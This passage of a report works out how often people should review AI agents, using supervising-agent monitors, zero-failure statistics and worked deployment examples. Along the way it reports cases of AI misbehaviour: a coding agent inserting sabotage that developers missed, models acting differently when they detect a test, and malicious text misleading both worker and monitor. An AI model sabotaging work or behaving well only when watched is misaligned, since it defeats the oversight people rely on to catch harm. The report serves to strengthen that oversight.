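| Errors that nobody catches | 0.5 | 2 |
| Share of runs with an uncaught error | 5% | 6% |

The work is only slightly less reliable, but four times as many errors get through because there is so much more work. If the supervising agent also shows the person where to look, and the person catches 90% of the errors it passes on, the share falls to 2.8%, but nearly twice as many errors still get through each hour as when the person worked alone. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the team cares about errors per job, as with typing mistakes, or about the total, as with leaks of members' addresses.

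The errors that the supervising agent misses are hard to find afterwards. In this example, about 3% of the runs it clears contain an error, so a person who spot-checked cleared runs and caught half the errors in them would need about 70 checks to find one. Spot checks are still worth doing because they are the only way to learn how much the supervising agent is missing, but finding no errors in a few checks doesn't prove that the agent works.

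The missed errors are also unlikely to be random. A supervising agent built on the same model as the workers may share their blind spots, and one given the same faulty instructions will approve work that follows those instructions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that monitoring agents face the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that monitoring identifies problems without preventing them. Malicious text that misleads a worker could also mislead its supervisor if both read it.

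People may also ignore the supervising agent when it is right. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted into their work. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code, saying they had not given the alert much thought.

Evidence from workplaces is mixed. At the company He and colleagues studied, software took over much of the reviewing without a visible rise in reversed changes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers said that AI review improved speed and quality, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with the volume. Overloaded teams may have adopted it sooner, which would hide a real benefit, or developers may have used the time it saved to submit more code.

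The safest arrangement lets the supervising agent pause a worker or call a person, but not approve a risky action, because a mistaken approval can do irreversible harm while a mistaken pause only wastes some time. On the forum, the supervising agent could approve routine edits to a private copy and stop a worker that tried to send mail, but a person would still decide whether to send it to 3,000 members.

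## When the evidence supports a longer interval

A team whose agents have worked well for a month will want to check them less often. Whether the team should do so depends on how many hours the agents ran and whether anyone would have noticed a failure.

### How much error-free running is enough

An agent that has run without failing may still have a failure rate above zero. Under the rule recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995), if something has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence. The paper was a reply to surgeons who claimed that keyhole operations had no complications. Dividing zero failures by the hours run to get a failure rate of zero is a similar mistake, and it would justify never checking the agent again.

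The 3 comes from the chance that an unreliable agent avoids failing by luck. An agent that fails at a rate of λ per hour has an e^(−λn) chance of running for n hours without failing, which drops to 5% when λn is about 3. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once per 1,000 hours, a team therefore needs about 3,000 hours without a failure. Similarly, 0.99^n drops below 5% at 299 runs, so a team needs about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6, so the 1,000-hour claim needs about 4,600 hours without a failure.

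Good agents often fail this test. An agent that fails once per 3,000 hours on average has a third of the target failure rate of one per 1,000, but only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 hours without a failure. If it fails once, the team needs about 4,700 hours in total to support the same claim.

One agent working eight hours a day would take 375 working days to run for 3,000 hours, and its developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Ten agents would take about 38 days, but their hours can be added together only if the agents fail independently, and agents with shared instructions may not.

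A clean record is also weak evidence about the distant future. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that an observer with no other knowledge should give a program that has run without failing only a 50% chance of running for as long again without failing. By their formula, a program that has run for 3,000 hours without failing has a 95% chance of running for about 158 more.

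### What missed failures do to the figures

If reviewers notice a share q of failures, they see failures at q times the true rate. After n hours with no failure noticed, the upper limit on the true rate is therefore 3/(qn).

| Claim at 95% confidence | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one failure per 100 hours | 300 hours | 600 hours | 1,500 hours |
| Fewer than one failure per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 6,000 hours | 15,000 hours |
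| At least 99% of runs succeed | 300 runs | 600 runs | 1,500 runs |

The value of q is also uncertain. A team whose reviewers caught 10 of 20 planted errors could have a q as low as 0.3, which would raise the 3,000 hours to 10,000. If most of the agent's real errors are the kind reviewers notice only 8% of the time, the figure rises to 37,500 hours.

Poor records can also make an agent look safer than it is. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied safety software that can fail by missing a danger or raising a false alarm. They found that records that did not distinguish the two could lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors tried to use them cautiously. An agent's log should likewise record the type of each error, since wrongly refusing a refund has different consequences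 from wrongly paying one.

Developers can also tune a system to pass a test, a possibility that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers for tests that allow no failures. If a team adjusts an agent's instructions until the agent completes 300 runs, the team needs 300 new runs on jobs it did not use for the adjustments.

The 95% limit suits the cap on serious harm, but the cost formula requires the team's best estimate of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% limits in further decisions to be conservative can backfire. Using the limit in the cost formula would make a team check too often.

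### A staged procedure

Laboratories face a similar choice about how often to recalibrate their instruments. *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), published by the international measurement bodies ILAC and OIML, describes a "staircase" method. The laboratory lengthens the next interval if an instrument's error is within, say, 80% of the permitted maximum, and shortens it if the error exceeds the maximum. One good result can be enough because the reading shows how close the instrument came to its limit. A clean agent run usually doesn't show how close the agent came to failing, so a team may need several before it lengthens the interval.

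A version for agents could work like this:

1. Write down the acceptable share of runs with an error and the acceptable chance of serious harm. Plant errors to measure q.
2. Start at about half the interval that the cost formula gives, or at the limit for serious harm if that is shorter.
3. After a set number of clean runs in a row, lengthen the interval by half, without exceeding the limit for serious harm. Then restart the count, because 30-minute runs reveal nothing about minute 40.
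4. After a run with an ordinary error, halve the interval and restart the count.
5. After serious harm, or a dangerous action that a safeguard had to block, stop the agent, fix the cause and return to step 1.
6. Return to step 1 after any change of model, tools, permissions or kind of task.

The number of clean runs required in step 3 determines where the interval settles. One halving cancels about 1.7 increases, so the interval settles when the agent completes the required streak about 63% of the time.

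| Clean runs needed before each increase | Share of runs with a noticed error where the interval settles |
|---|---|
| 2 | 21% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 12 | 4% |
| 30 | 1.5% |

Two clean runs are very weak evidence, but they can be enough to justify a longer interval when errors only waste time. For the earlier agent, with one error per 480 minutes and perfect checks, the interval that wastes the least time is 98 minutes, even though about 18% of runs that long contain an error. Requiring 30 clean runs would keep the interval far too short.

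Under this procedure, careless reviewing lengthens the interval, because reviewers who stop reading find no errors. A team should therefore lengthen the interval only if its reviewers are still catching their usual share of planted errors, and it should record its reasons. *Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals for Laboratory Standards* (2019), from the US standards institute NIST, requires documented evidence for a longer interval and lists a lack of funds or the loss of competent staff as inadequate reasons. Teams with more agents than reviewers will be tempted to lengthen the interval for similar reasons.

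Steps 3 and 4 are unsuitable for controlling serious harm because they would shorten the interval only after someone had been hurt. The limit for serious harm should instead grow with the number of clean hours. If the acceptable chance is 0.1% per run and q is 1, 3,000 clean hours support a one-hour interval and 6,000 support a two-hour interval. If q is 0.5, the same hours support intervals half as long.

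Researchers disagree about whether a record of accident-free operation can justify further operation when lives are at stake. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, show mathematically that it can for self-driving vehicles, but only if people start out confident. To be 95% sure that a fixed fleet will drive as far again without an accident, they must have been 82% sure at the outset that the vehicles had no dangerous fault. For five times that distance, they must have been 92% sure. Bishop and colleagues consider such confidence plausible for very simple systems, but not generally for complex ones that depend on machine learning. They suggest that assuming a very low failure rate instead of zero can work for short periods.

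*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, a 2022 talk, argues that relying on accident-free testing exposes the public to undue risk, and that releasing updates in phases does too. This objection is strong for an agent that could harm outsiders, who would bear the risk while the team gathered evidence, but weak for an agent whose mistakes only waste its own team's time.

A team can gather evidence more safely by still requiring approval while it counts how many actions need correction. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an agent for scientific computing that may read anything and edit the user's own project files without asking, but needs approval for other edits and for every job it submits. Its developers would remove the approval requirement for one class of actions at a time, once they have evidence that the agent can carry out that class reliably without human correction. If a team can tolerate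 a 1% error rate for a class, it would need about 300 approved actions in a row without a correction, or 600 if reviewers notice half the errors.

### How much evidence survives a change

Discarding all earlier evidence after every change is wasteful, but counting all of it in full is unsafe. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how much evidence to keep for a self-driving car that had driven through a winter without failing and was about to drive in summer. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure counted for about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would have added little, because the result depended on how sure the assessors were that summer was no more dangerous, which the example assumed to be 90%.

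The 12% is specific to that example, but it suggests that little of a record may carry over even when the change is favourable. When a coding agent moves from one web project to a similar one, about a tenth of its clean hours might still count, if the team has good reasons to think the new project is no harder.

The calculation is for a car that did not change, so it makes no allowance for replacing an agent's model. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small repair to a program can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse the program may become. Replacing an agent's model changes far more than a repair does. The safest default is to count no hours from the old model, although its record is still useful for choosing which jobs to test first.

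Hours from a test environment are also weaker evidence than hours of real work, because models can often tell that they are in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may then behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences. A team can't correct for this by discounting the test hours, because it doesn't know whether the model behaved better or worse than it would in real work.

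Telling the model that the work is real doesn't solve the problem. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still indicated that they were being tested 15% to 55% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Test hours remain useful for finding ordinary errors. To judge the risk of serious harm, a team should rely mainly on real work done while human approval was still required. It should also give less weight to old evidence when incidents contradict it. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests.

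### One policy for three deployments

The same policy gives very different results for a coding agent in an isolated copy of a project, an agent that issues refunds for an online shop, and an agent that can change live systems. The inputs below are illustrative assumptions unless a source is named.

Suppose the coding agent has a neglect time (NT) of two hours, meaning that a fifth of its runs contain an uncorrected error by then. If errors occur at a constant rate, that is one every nine hours. A check-in takes 5 minutes plus 12 seconds of reading for each minute of running, and reviewers notice half the errors. If a spoiled minute counts the same as a minute of the operator's time, the cost formula gives an interval of 42 minutes, so each check-in takes about 13 minutes. The safety limit would allow one person to oversee four agents, but three is the better choice because in the queueing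 model that person is busy more than three-quarters of the time with four agents and just under two-thirds with three.

About 4% of 42-minute runs would contain an error that a reviewer notices, so the team should require 12 clean runs before each increase. Starting at 20 minutes, it could move to 30 after 12 clean runs and to 42 after another 12, for a total of ten hours of agent time. The detection probability, q, matters most, because halving it would raise the combined cost of checks and errors by 53%, compared with 41% for halving NT.

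This agent could also work overnight. It would have about a 59% chance of making an uncorrected error in eight hours, but the team would risk only the night's work if the agent used an isolated copy of the project, with no passwords or connections that lead out of it. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight agent with suitable limits. That agent could inspect files, write reports, build tools and do reversible local maintenance, but it could not make payments, publish anything or make destructive changes.

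The shop uses four copies of its refund agent, each handling 40 requests an hour. The main danger is a shared fault, such as a misread returns policy. Suppose such a fault begins every 200 working hours on average and makes all four copies wrongly pay $30 on a quarter of their requests. NT is then about 45 hours, when there is a 20% chance that a fault has begun. But a fault would cost $1,200 an hour, so waiting that long would be a bad idea.

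A person spends 12 minutes at each check-in reading ten randomly chosen decisions, including refusals. If the person notices 80% of wrong payments, each decision has a 20% chance of exposing the fault, and reading ten gives an 89% chance. With the operator's time at $60 an hour, the best interval is about 1 hour 48 minutes, and the average fault then costs about $1,340. Software should also pause the agents if total payments are unusually high, and a person should approve large refunds.

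The fault rate matters most here because the shop knows least about it. If faults came every 20 hours instead of every 200, the interval would fall to 34 minutes. Confirming the assumed rate would take about 670 hours without a noticed fault, or 84 eight-hour days. Running more copies would not speed this up, because they all share the same faults.

For the agent with access to live systems, suppose each change has a one in 1,000 chance of immediately doing serious harm. If the team accepts a 0.1% chance of such harm, NT is a single change, so a person has to approve every one. Each agent proposes 15 changes a day, and each change takes 10 minutes to review. Reviewing the changes from two agents takes 63% of an eight-hour day, and a third agent would raise that to 94%. Between changes, the agents may read and investigate freely, but a person checks in after an hour in case one is stuck.

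Without safeguards, two such agents would do serious harm about once every 33 working days. A second model that blocks 89% of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's experiment, would extend that to about 300 days. Adding a human reviewer who caught half of the remaining dangerous actions would extend it to about 600 days, but one who did no better than Anthropic's testers would extend it only to 320. The chance of harm per change matters most. If it were one in 100, even the reviewer who caught half would let serious harm through every 61 days. Removing the agents' ability to delete data would help more than making the review quicker or slower.

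| | Coding agent | Refund agents | Agents with live access |
|---|---|---|---|
| NT (assumed) | 2 hours | 45 hours | One change |
| IT | 13 minutes | 12 minutes | 10 minutes per change |
| q | 0.5 (assumed) | 0.89 (from the sample size) | 0.5 (assumed), after a second model |
| Main trigger | Review of the plan, then a clock | A clock and a spending limit | Approval of each change |
| Interval | 42 minutes | 1 hour 48 minutes | No unapproved changes |
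| Agents per person | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Input that matters most | Detection probability | Fault rate | Chance of serious harm per change |

### Signs that the interval is wrong

At the cheapest interval, the fixed time spent on check-ins equals the time lost to errors, whatever the detection probability. For the coding agent, each comes to about 7 minutes per hour of running. A team can add up both figures every month. If errors cost much more than checks, the interval is too long, and if checks cost much more than errors, it is too short. Errors that nobody has found are missing from the total, so it is worth watching for other signs that the interval is too long:

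- Reviewers often find errors that began early in a run, or in a previous run that someone approved.
- A growing share of each check-in goes on redoing work.
- Customers or colleagues find errors before the reviewers do.
- Check-ins take longer than planned, so reviewers start to skim.
- Reviews never find anything.

The last sign is ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped noticing errors. For the coding agent, a reviewer should find an error in about 4% of runs, so 80 reviews in a row would turn up no errors by chance only about 5% of the time. Planting a few errors would then show whether the reviewers still catch them.

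An interval may be too short if check-ins almost never change what the agent does next, if agents spend more time waiting than working, or if people approve requests faster and faster or turn check-ins off. Before lengthening the interval, the team should make sure it wasn't kept short to catch rare, serious failures.

One bad week is weak evidence for changing the interval in either direction. AASHTO re:source, which assesses construction-materials laboratories, lists reacting to single results as a drawback of the staircase. It also notes that laboratories with overlong intervals may have to recall test reports. Similarly, a team that discovers an old fault in its agent's work needs to recheck everything the agent has produced since the last check-in that could have revealed the fault.
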